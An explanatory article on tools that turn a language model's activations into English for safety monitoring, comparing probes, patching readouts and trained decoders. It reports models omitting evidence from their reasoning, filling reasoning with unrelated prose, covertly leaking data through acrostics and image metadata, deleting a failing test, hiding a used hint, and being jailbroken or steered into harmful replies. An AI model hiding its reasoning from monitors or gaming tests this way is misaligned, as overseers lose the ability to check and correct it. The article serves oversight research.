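# Relying on one learned translator to read a language model's internal states

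## Why overseers want a model's internal states put into words

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots and coding agents are language models with instructions and tools attached. The people responsible for their safety can read everything these systems receive and write, but not the long calculation in between. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number in that calculation, but a person can't tell what the numbers mean by looking at them. Several research groups have therefore built tools that turn the numbers into English sentences, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already runs safety monitors built on such tools. Most of the tools are themselves neural networks, as hard to understand as the models they describe.

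### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model combines a token's list with information from the tokens before it and adds the result to the list. After the last layer, it uses the list at the final position to give every possible next token a probability, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

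An *activation* is the list of numbers, or vector *h*, that a model holds at one layer for one token. In a large model, each activation has thousands of entries. A page of 500 tokens passing through 60 layers yields 30,000 activations. The model they come from is the *target model*.

No programmer decided what the entries in a model's internal states stand for. Developers design only the training process, and the network learns the rest, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Reading the entries one by one reveals little, because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. Humanlike output also doesn't imply a humanlike method. Their review describes a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a strategy based on Fourier transforms rather than adding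 and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked out this strategy only afterwards.

### Scores and feature lists

The simplest way to read an activation is a *probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to detect one property. To build a probe for dishonesty, the researcher collects activations from honest and dishonest statements and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high when the activation *h* comes from a dishonest statement and low otherwise. Scoring a new activation takes very little computation, so a developer can run probes constantly. But someone has to choose the property in advance and find labelled examples of it, and the probe will detect only that property, if it detects even that. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. If most of the dishonest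 examples were about money, the probe may have learned to detect money.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no question in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions *v₁, v₂, …* and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

*h ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …*, with nearly all of the weights *aᵢ* equal to zero.

Researchers call each direction a feature and usually name it by looking at the texts where its weight is high. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic still use the method and called it "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* (2026).

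A sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs a list of concepts and their strengths, perhaps "examinations 2.7, software 2.1, suspicion 0.8". The list doesn't show how the concepts relate, so this one would fit either a model that has registered that someone is testing it or a model reading a news story about exam software. A sentence can specify who is testing whom, and it can mention something nobody thought to ask about. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives this readability as the reason researchers propose text-producing tools for monitoring, whereas a probe produces only a score.

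### From activation to decision

All the methods that produce sentences follow the same steps. A researcher takes an activation from the target model and feeds it to a *translator*, meaning any learned system that turns activations into natural language. A person reads the resulting text, or a language model called a *judge model* scores it on behalf of human overseers. Based on this, someone decides whether to release the model, block an action, or open an investigation.

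There are three general ways to do the translating:

- A *patching-based readout* inserts the activation into another prompt and lets a copy of the model, with no extra training, continue the text.
- A trained translator is a second model that researchers have taught to describe activations or to answer questions about them.
- *Self-explanation* leaves the work to the target model, which makes its own statement about its internal states or the causes of its behaviour.

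A headline number can be several steps removed from the internal readouts behind it. For example, Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 for *evaluation awareness*, among other things. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has lighter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). A score of 1 meant the readouts showed no trace of evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or the awareness had no link to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or more meant the readouts connected the awareness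 to a concrete choice.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Errors in the readouts, whichever tools produced them, carry through to the 43%, as do errors by the investigator and the judge. Separately, cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

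### What written reasoning leaves out

Overseers would have less need to put a model's internal states into words if they could learn enough from the text it writes. For some years they could learn a good deal from it. Current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it. Actions alone are often enough to expose something as blatant as wiping a database. But when a model does badly on a test, its actions are a poor guide to whether it was unable to do better or held back on purpose, and its reasoning can show which.

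The most detailed public evidence that this source is providing less information is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, Astra works through a task and another model, the monitor, judges some aspect of how Astra did it. In some tests, OpenAI plants a hint and the monitor must tell whether it influenced the answer. In others, the monitor looks for signs that Astra cheated on a coding task. OpenAI varied what the monitor could see and used a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

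A monitor that saw only the written reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and so did a monitor that saw everything. Most of the loss in the reasoning-only tests occurred because Astra wrote less, more often wrote nothing or nearly nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote at length, the gap mostly closed. Longer reasoning did not close it in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In those tests, the planted change shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but Astra wrote a rationale that looked independent of the change.

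OpenAI also tested Astra with written reasoning switched off. It could still do far more than earlier models could under the same condition, including tasks that require an immediate numeric answer and so leave no room to write out the working. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the model's time horizon without written reasoning (roughly, the length of task it can manage, measured by how long a human would take) may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to customers, but the ability still matters because a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning gives a monitor less to read.

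OpenAI also tested how well the model can control the form of its reasoning by pairing exam questions with instructions such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official had a certain nickname and told it to think about anything else. Astra answered correctly after filling its reasoning with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, which would have given a monitor no information about where the answer came from.

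There are good reasons not to read too much into this. The control tests show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it does unprompted, and in OpenAI's alignment tests Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, a specialised monitor with access to the full record caught almost all of it. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but part of that gain is not very reassuring. In one test both models secretly leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image metadata.

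The most reassuring finding is that Astra apparently cannot hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated prose. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning, but the number of such tasks has just grown.

Anthropic's published evidence is thinner. Its June 2026 system card for the earlier Mythos 5 describes that model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of previous models, and reports that the model did not always put its awareness of being evaluated into words. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, a still earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, and more often in tests of behaviors such as resistance to shutdown. That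 29% and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 do not show a trend, because the later measure also requires that the awareness shaped a choice. The 43% also does not show how much Mythos 5.2 leaves out of its written reasoning, because it includes both awareness the model wrote down and awareness it did not.

Still, measuring a model's internal states has one clear advantage over counting what appears in its chain of thought, since that count can fall just because the model has started to write less. OpenAI used this kind of count to measure evaluation awareness in simulated coding work, and found it in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release stresses the need for auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought, and the system card names activation monitoring as one candidate.

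### What a translation can claim

A translator gives an overseer fluent, specific sentences about a model's internal states. But the translator is itself a neural network that nobody can read, so the overseer still needs a reason to believe those sentences.

The property at stake is *faithfulness*, the degree to which a description is true of what the target model represents or computes. Fluency is no evidence of it, and a description can also be true and useless. Denamganaï treats truth as a relation between activations and accounts, in which many different accounts can be true of one activation. "The model is processing text" is true of all of them. To separate such accounts from useful ones he defines the informativeness of an account *c* as

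*I(c) = −log μ(c)*,

where *μ(c)* is the share of activations of which *c* is true. The empty account has *μ* = 1 and so scores zero, while an account true of one activation in a thousand scores about 6.9 with natural logarithms. A translator can therefore stay truthful by being vague. Each specific detail it adds makes the text more useful if true, and is one more thing that may be false.

How an overseer could check a detail depends on what the detail is about. For example, a coding agent told to repair a program might instead delete the failing test. Given an activation from just before the deletion, a translator might make three claims: the user wants the failing test fixed, the model expects no review of the change, and the model is deleting the test because it expects no review.

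That the user wants the test fixed is a claim about the input text. Anyone can open the transcript and look.

The claim that the model expects no review is about what the activation encodes. The transcript may not mention review, and if it does, that shows only that the model had access to the information. Settling the claim requires evidence from inside the network, and a probe for the same property could be a first step.

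Saying that the agent deleted the test "for that reason" is a claim about how the model reached its decision. An activation can encode an expectation that has no effect on what the model does next. The agent might have deleted the test even with a reviewer watching, because deletion was the shortest route to a clean run. To find out, a researcher would have to change the expectation inside the model and see whether the behaviour changed.

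Denamganaï draws the same division, between truths about the input, truths that the hidden state determines and truths about the whole computation. He argues that only truths about the input can be checked without access to what the model knows, while most of what monitors care about, such as plans and intentions, belongs to the computation. No answer key exists for a model's internal states, a problem researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*. Any experiment that labels a description of an activation true or false has to solve that problem or assume it away. Denamganaï's tests avoid it by using only false details that a reader can check against the conversation.

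In his framework, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on questions the transcript leaves open. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build trust in a translator by checking its easy claims, because the claims an overseer can verify by reading the transcript are the ones that didn't require a translator.

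## Placing an activation in a new prompt (Patchscopes and SelfIE)

A language model turns activations into text every time it writes a reply. Patching-based readouts use this ability, and they are easy to try because they need no labels or extra training. Two groups published versions in early 2024, one called Patchscopes and the other SelfIE. Trained translators have since outperformed both by a wide margin, but many of them keep the central step of inserting an activation into a prompt.

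### From a sentence to a readout

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the method as a set of choices. A model *M* processes a source prompt *S*, and the researcher stores the activation *h* from layer *ℓ* and position *i*. To read it, the researcher picks a second prompt *T*, a position *i′* in that prompt, a model *M′*, a layer *ℓ′* of that model, and a function *f* that can adjust the activation on the way. While *M′* processes *T*, the researcher overwrites one activation:

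*h′(i′, ℓ′) ← f(h(i, ℓ))*

The layers after *ℓ′* then run as usual, and *M′* writes a continuation. In the basic version *M′* is a copy of *M* and *f* changes nothing. (Ghandeharioun and colleagues call *M′* the "target model" because the activation lands there, so in their paper the target does the reading.)

Suppose the input is "The ship left Lisbon for the United States in May." The researcher stores the activation for "States" at layer 10, then runs the model on the prompt "The largest city in x" and replaces the activation for the placeholder "x" with the stored one. This prompt doesn't include the sentence about the ship, so if the model continues with "is New York City", the stored activation contained enough information to identify the country.

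The layers after the insertion may have retrieved the name of the city, as they would for an ordinary question about the United States, so the activation need not have contained it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the remaining layers.

In one example, Patchscopes took the activation for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. Each activation was placed in a second prompt, which listed three names with short descriptions and ended in the placeholder. Given the activation from layer 1 or 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". Given the one from layer 5, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales. Given the one from layer 6, it described Diana herself, with her dates and her humanitarian work. A probe could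 have shown this sequence only if someone had listed the country and the title as candidates.

### The logit lens as a special case

After its last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

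*p = softmax(W h)*

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would have predicted had it stopped at that layer.

In Patchscopes terms, the logit lens inserts the activation at the last layer and leaves it unchanged. No layers remain to process it, so the second prompt has no effect, and the readout is a ranking of single tokens. The tuned lens, a later variant, also inserts the activation at the last layer but first applies a trained affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector).

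Inserting the activation at an earlier layer lets the remaining layers process it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this with a prompt that repeats random tokens in the pattern "token → token", which encourages the model to name whatever is in the final position. On four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, they measured how often the readout matched the model's final prediction. From layer 10 upward, the method beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, by as much as 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens.

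### The main results from 2024

The test closest to what an overseer might want measured how accurately facts about named things could be read out, such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations for the names from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and compared the readouts with probes on twelve tasks. The readouts were significantly more accurate on six tasks, less accurate on one, and about as accurate on the other five. For chief executives, the readouts were correct 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe.

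That comparison makes the readouts look better than they are, because the probe could output only answers that appeared in its training data, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. For example, few companies share a chief executive, so a probe tested on new companies would seldom have had the right answer available.

A Patchscope usually targets one attribute or description, but SelfIE by default prompts the model to summarize whatever is in the activation. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) worked mainly with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. They put five placeholder tokens where the user's message would go, began the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", and replaced all five placeholders with the stored activation at layer 3.

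A model that has begun a sentence tends to finish it plausibly, whatever the activation contains. If the readout is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the activation. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word *t*:

*score(t) = P(t | prompt, earlier words, h) − P(t | prompt, earlier words)*

A word that is just as likely without the activation scores near zero. But the earlier words stay in place in both terms, so if the activation causes one wrong word, the score can't show that the word is wrong.

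SelfIE's main accuracy test used descriptions of a simulated text-game world. The model was prompted to choose between two possible states of an object, such as open or closed, given only an activation. SelfIE was correct 60 to 80% of the time, about as often as a probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

The SelfIE editing experiment is stronger evidence that the readouts track something the model uses. The researchers gave the model dilemmas along with an instruction to value humans above aliens, which it always followed. They then edited one layer to produce an activation that SelfIE had read as being about equality, and the model weighed humans and aliens equally in 96% of 100 new scenarios. When they chose the activations for the edit at random, it did so in 1%. The result supports the readings of the activations used in the edit, but it doesn't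 show how many other readings were wrong.

### Counting an answer from any layer

A researcher using a Patchscope has to choose an insertion layer without knowing in advance which one will work. In the attribute tests, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every layer and counted a readout as correct if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one of them. They compared this with a probe that made a single prediction. In a separate test on two-step questions, they accepted a success from any pair of source and insertion layers.

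*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes this any-layer rule for Llama 3.1 8B, whose 32 layers yield 32 continuations per activation. The rule counts a success if any of them contains the answer. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of containing the answer by luck, the rule would count a success 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48% of the time. Real continuations resemble one another, so the inflation is smaller. But luck matters most when there are few plausible answers, and Patchscopes scored highest when the question was which sport an athlete plays.

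Under the any-layer rule, Patchscopes averaged 38% on Llama and 27% on Ministral, a model of similar size from Mistral. With one source layer and one insertion layer, the scores on the Llama tasks ranged from 4% to 22%. The second test also fixed the source layer at 15, where the first had averaged over fifteen, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Nor were the scores stable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama test one job after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 38% to 49%. (Their main finding, that a model given only the input text does better still, bears on where the content of a translation comes from.)

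The rule is a defensible way to test whether an activation contains enough information to recover a known fact. It is much less useful for predicting how the tool would perform in use, because an overseer would see 32 continuations, several of them contradictory, and have no answer key for picking the right one.

### Layers, scale and prompt

Much of the trouble with this approach comes from putting an activation where the model would never have produced it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies this as a key limitation of Patchscopes, because the insertion can push the model's later activations outside the range seen in training.

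Inserting the activation at the same depth it came from avoids a mismatch in depth, but it leaves the placeholder "x" in the layers below. If the insertion happens at layer 7, every token the model writes afterwards can still draw on "x" from the earlier layers. For "Paris Hilton", Ghandeharioun and colleagues got readouts about pasta, then the hotel chain, then the socialite as they moved to later layers. From layer 7 onward, the model described the placeholder instead, in one case as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Early insertion avoids this problem, and Chen and colleagues likewise found that inserting below layer 20 generally worked better. However, it creates a larger mismatch when the activation comes from deep in the model.

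Facts about the entity also become harder to extract from late source layers, where the activation has shifted toward predicting the next token.

The accuracy of the description also depends on the size of the inserted vector. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) took directions found by a sparse autoencoder, multiplied each by a scale factor, and inserted it into the prompt "What does X mean?" Different directions needed different scales, and most gave accurate descriptions only within a narrow range. Outside that range, the model's definitions were still fluent but no longer accurate. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature for event-handling code. The untrained readout was about a small hill or mound of earth at scale 1, a device that detects events at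 scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3.

Users have to choose the scale. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a grader model picks the most coherent set of tokens from several scales. This makes sense if wrong scales produce jumbled tokens, but it would do little for sentences like those about the hill and the meeting, which are coherent. Even so, according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one current tool for comparing two versions of a model combines Patchscopes with the logit lens and steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output).

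The wording of the second prompt is another source of error, particularly with small models. In the text-game test, 27% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did not follow the instruction to choose between two options, compared with 4% for the 70-billion version. Among the answers that did follow it, the smaller model was about as accurate as the larger one.

Patchscopes and SelfIE have done badly in recent comparisons on broader questions. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took the final activation from short texts of six kinds, including news, chat messages and scientific abstracts, and asked about each text's gist and one detail. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes gave an answer to 99% of the questions but scored 0.03 out of 1, and SelfIE scored 0.12. Three earlier kinds of trained decoder, each built on the same Llama model, scored between 0.42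 and 0.49, and the best version of Zhao and colleagues' trained method scored 0.62.

The set-up probably explains some of that gap. Zhao and colleagues asked direct questions instead of using the original example-based prompt, and they used one layer per method, so Patchscopes lost the benefit of the any-layer rule. The decoders had also been trained on the same kinds of text. Still, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports the same pattern with different measures, with the worst results on specific facts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that a small amount of fine-tuning clearly beat untrained patching at describing a model's features.

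### Small trained adapters

Pepper and colleagues leave the language model frozen and train only the function *f* that adjusts the activation before insertion. Their simplest useful version is

*f(h) = αh + b*,

with one number *α* for the scale and one vector *b* that is the same for every input. For Llama 3.1 8B that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. They trained it on vectors with known descriptions, such as sparse autoencoder features and their labels.

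The constant vector *b* accounts for about 85% of the improvement in prediction loss, the measure that training minimises, but it carries no information about the activation being read. When Pepper and colleagues fed in a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of the improvement in loss therefore comes from teaching the model what a label looks like.

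The adapters also did well on tests of content, which are better evidence. Given vectors for Wikipedia topics it had not trained on, the best adapter produced descriptions that matched the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 1% without training. That adapter used a full matrix with 16.8 million parameters. The version with 4,097 parameters reached 79%. However, the large adapter did not generalize to other kinds of vectors. On sparse autoencoder features, it did worse than no adapter, while the small one trained on the same topics did better.

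The most relevant test for oversight used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues generated descriptions at every layer and token for 500 such questions. The unstated name appeared in at least one description in 91% of cases with the adapter and 56% without it. Linear probes identified the name in 86% of cases.

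This is again a lenient count. Where both versions of the readout succeeded, only 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, compared with 0.4% for the untrained readout. At the adapter's rate, about one description in 23 names Plato and nothing marks it as correct, so a reader would need to suspect Plato already to know to search for him.

### Reading one model with another

In principle, a large or well-understood model could read other models' activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this only between models of the same family. Using Vicuna 13B to read Vicuna 7B's activations generally improved the descriptions, but the equivalent test with Pythia models showed no improvement.

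An activation doesn't have the same meaning in different model families, so moving one between families requires a conversion. Li and colleagues trained an affine function to convert Llama activations for Ministral. Accuracy on their six tasks ranged from 0 to 14%. They called the results inconsistent but acknowledged that better training might help.

Heavier training does help, though it gives up the approach's original advantage of needing no training. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* converts each activation into a sequence of artificial tokens and also fine-tunes the model that reads them. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer questions about activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models nearly as well as models reading their own.

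*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) feeds activations from several model families into a translator built for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier sorted the resulting descriptions into the correct one of nine categories 85 to 94% of the time, compared with 95% for descriptions of Qwen's own activations. Sorting by category is a coarse test, though. In one set of outputs, apparently all for the same article, every description mentions cancer and a medical publication, but the Qwen version is about prevention trials, another is about prostate imaging, and a third is about a debate over diet.

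## Decoders trained to answer questions about activations

A language model can learn to read activations if it trains on enough of them paired with correct answers, but those answers are hard to get. In *LatentQA* (2026; preprint 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt got around this by using instructions to give a model a known property, then training a decoder to find that property in the model's activations. Later question-answering decoders build on this method.

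### Making the training data

Suppose the instruction is "Imagine you are a pirate" and the user then asks what color the sky is. The method turns this into a training example in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview model writes the instruction, the user's question and a reply in character.
2. The same model writes questions and answers about the property, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
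3. The target model processes the conversation, and the researchers store its activations from layer 15.
4. A copy of the target model, called the decoder, receives the activations and one of the questions, and training adjusts it to produce the answer.

In many examples, the researchers withhold the activations for the instruction itself, because the decoder could learn to copy the words "you are a pirate" from them. The question about the sky doesn't mention pirates, but its activations still carry information from the instruction before it.

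For activations *H*, a question *q* and an answer made up of tokens *a₁, a₂, …*, training minimises

*L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | H, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)*,

where *θ* stands for a small set of adjustments to the decoder's weights. The loss falls as the decoder gives the written answer a higher probability, and the target model itself doesn't change. The activations go in at layer 0, in place of a row of question marks, and the decoder learns to handle the mismatch in depth.

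The dataset has 16,732 examples, of which 4,670 concern goals, 3,359 concern personas and 8,703 concern information supplied in the prompt. The labels record what the instruction said, which may differ from what the activations contain. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* calls them "pseudo-labels". If an activation holds no trace of the property in question, the decoder can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common for that kind of question. It then produces a guess that is worded just like an answer based on the activation.

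### LatentQA's results

Pan and colleagues first tested the decoder on facts about named things, reusing tasks from Patchscopes. On Llama 3 8B, it averaged 70% across six tasks, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. The gap with Patchscopes was widest for countries' currencies, where the decoder scored 87% and Patchscopes 24%. The probe figures came from the Patchscopes paper, which used an older model, so that comparison is loose. As with Patchscopes, some answers may come from the decoder's own knowledge.

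In another test, closer to an audit, the researchers told the model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists and gave it the same everyday requests each time. The decoder received activations only from the user's messages, which were worded identically for every scientist. GPT-4 then used the decoder's answers to pick a name from the list. This was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than having GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including the model's replies. Accuracy rose from 12% to 92% as the target model and decoder grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

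Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may invent answers, but they argue that it could not score this well if it only invented them. They also used it in reverse, choosing a question and an answer and then adjusting the target model until the decoder favoured that answer. When they steered the model this way toward a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist, it gave harmful responses to all 30 harmful requests, having given none before. So the decoder has learned a real connection between some descriptions and the activations behind them, although this does little to show whether any single answer is right.

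*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint. However, the next group to use the training data found that it worked.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to answer free-form questions about activations it is given. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted one that could cope with questions unlike those in its training. They used about a million examples:

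- 64,000 were LatentQA questions about a model's instructions.
- 336,000 were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 asked for the text just before or just after the tokens whose activations the oracle received.

The text-prediction examples need no human or model to write the answers, so researchers can produce as many as they like.

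A prompt to the oracle gives the layer number, one "?" per activation, and the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each "?", the researchers add the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at layer 1:

*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

The bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so users don't have to search for a working scale as they do with untrained readouts. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing *h* outright, as LatentQA does, but at layer 1 this made the activations grow 100,000-fold during training.

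The researchers trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The Qwen oracle took only 10 hours to train on one H100 data-center chip.

### Finding what fine-tuning put in

The main tests used versions of these models that had been fine-tuned to have something to hide. The oracles had been trained on activations from the original models only.

In the Taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers demanded the word, collected activations while the model processed the demand, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It did noticeably better with a single activation from the start of the model's reply, but an auditor would have no way of knowing in advance to use that one.

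In another test, Llama received a hidden instruction in an encoded form and followed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. A simple method with no access to activations did better than both. It starts a user message with words like "The secret is" and has Llama complete the message.

Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles with patching on a set of 100 invented people. They fine-tuned models on facts such as each person's favourite food and sport, then showed them only "My name is" and a name. A copy without oracle training, which amounts to a Patchscope, answered about 5% of questions correctly from the activations. With full training, the oracles for the open models reached about 14%, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models scored over 80% when asked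 directly, but only about 55% on yes-or-no versions, where guessing gives 50%. The facts may therefore not have been firmly present in the activations.

The researchers also tried to identify what fine-tuning had changed in six models that had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the oracle the difference. A GPT-5 agent then used the oracle's answers to form a hypothesis. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with an older tool that combines Patchscopes and steering. A score of 2 means the agent found the topic, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Five of the six models behaved normally outside their topic, so there was little more to find. The oracle's main advantage was convenience, since the older tool needs tuning for each task.

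Each of these models had one or a few behaviours added in isolation. Commercial training changes many things at once, and Karvonen and colleagues say that oracles still need testing on models trained that way.

### More data and more kinds of it

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on LatentQA questions alone, then added the yes-or-no questions, then the text-prediction task. The full mixture scored highest in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error in the other two.

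Adding datasets increases both the variety and the amount of training data, so the researchers also ran a comparison on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. Using text prediction for 60% of the examples improved most scores, even though it left fewer question-and-answer examples. Using all one million examples improved the scores further.

The gains were uneven. For Claude Haiku 3.5, every training mixture gave about the same result on the invented people. On the secret-keeping tests, oracles trained only on LatentQA questions came within the margin of error of the best earlier interpretability methods, but they were less dependable. When tested on whether they could tell which gender a model had learned to assume for its user, they scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best.

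### Passing the answer through a list of concepts

An activation oracle gives no indication of what in the activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this easier to trace by splitting the translator in two. An encoder scores 32,768 learned concepts at each token and keeps only the top 16:

*a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)*

Here *a* is the activation, *W_enc* and *b* produce the scores, TopK sets all but the highest scores to zero, and *W_emb* turns the remaining scores back into a vector. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives only *a′* and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer.

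The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder reads activations from one stretch of 16 tokens, and the decoder predicts the next 16. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as the user's job.

On user attributes left out of training, this decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, the effect of the bottleneck varied. When a jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the 16-concept version identified the harmful request 50% of the time, and no other method reached 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

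Huang and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B the answer to a maths question as a "top-secret shortcut" and asked afterwards whether it had used one. The model tended to make up a clever calculation. The trained decoders revealed the hint far more often than the model did, but the best one was again a decoder with the bottleneck removed.

The concept list is most useful when the decoder gives a surprising answer. Llama usually explains its refusals by citing users' safety. But when the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability for about half of 50 harmful requests. For 48 of the 50, one of the strongest concepts had a description that included legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support, but it is weak because the same description also covers full stops and references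 to future events. A request for bomb-making instructions could also activate legal concepts without the law being the reason for the refusal.

The other example is stronger. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When asked what the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had also corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons.

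At sixteen concepts per token, a 50-token prompt can also produce a list of up to 800 entries. The list limits what could have influenced the answer, but the network that turns the list into an answer is still opaque.

### Questions that supply the answer

The wording of a question can matter more than anything else the user controls. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used an oracle to look for signs that a model settles on an answer before it reasons. As a check, the researchers included activations from tokens where the model had already stated its choice to walk rather than drive. They kept these activations the same and changed only the question:

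| Question to the oracle | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

With the first wording, an auditor would have concluded that the activations contained no answer, even though the model had just written it down. But the last wording leaves only two options, and random guessing would get at least 11 out of 16 right about one time in ten. An oracle biased towards the word "walk" would do even better.

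The order of the options can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then asking again with the two words swapped and averaging the results. This cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but not a general preference for the word "evaluation".

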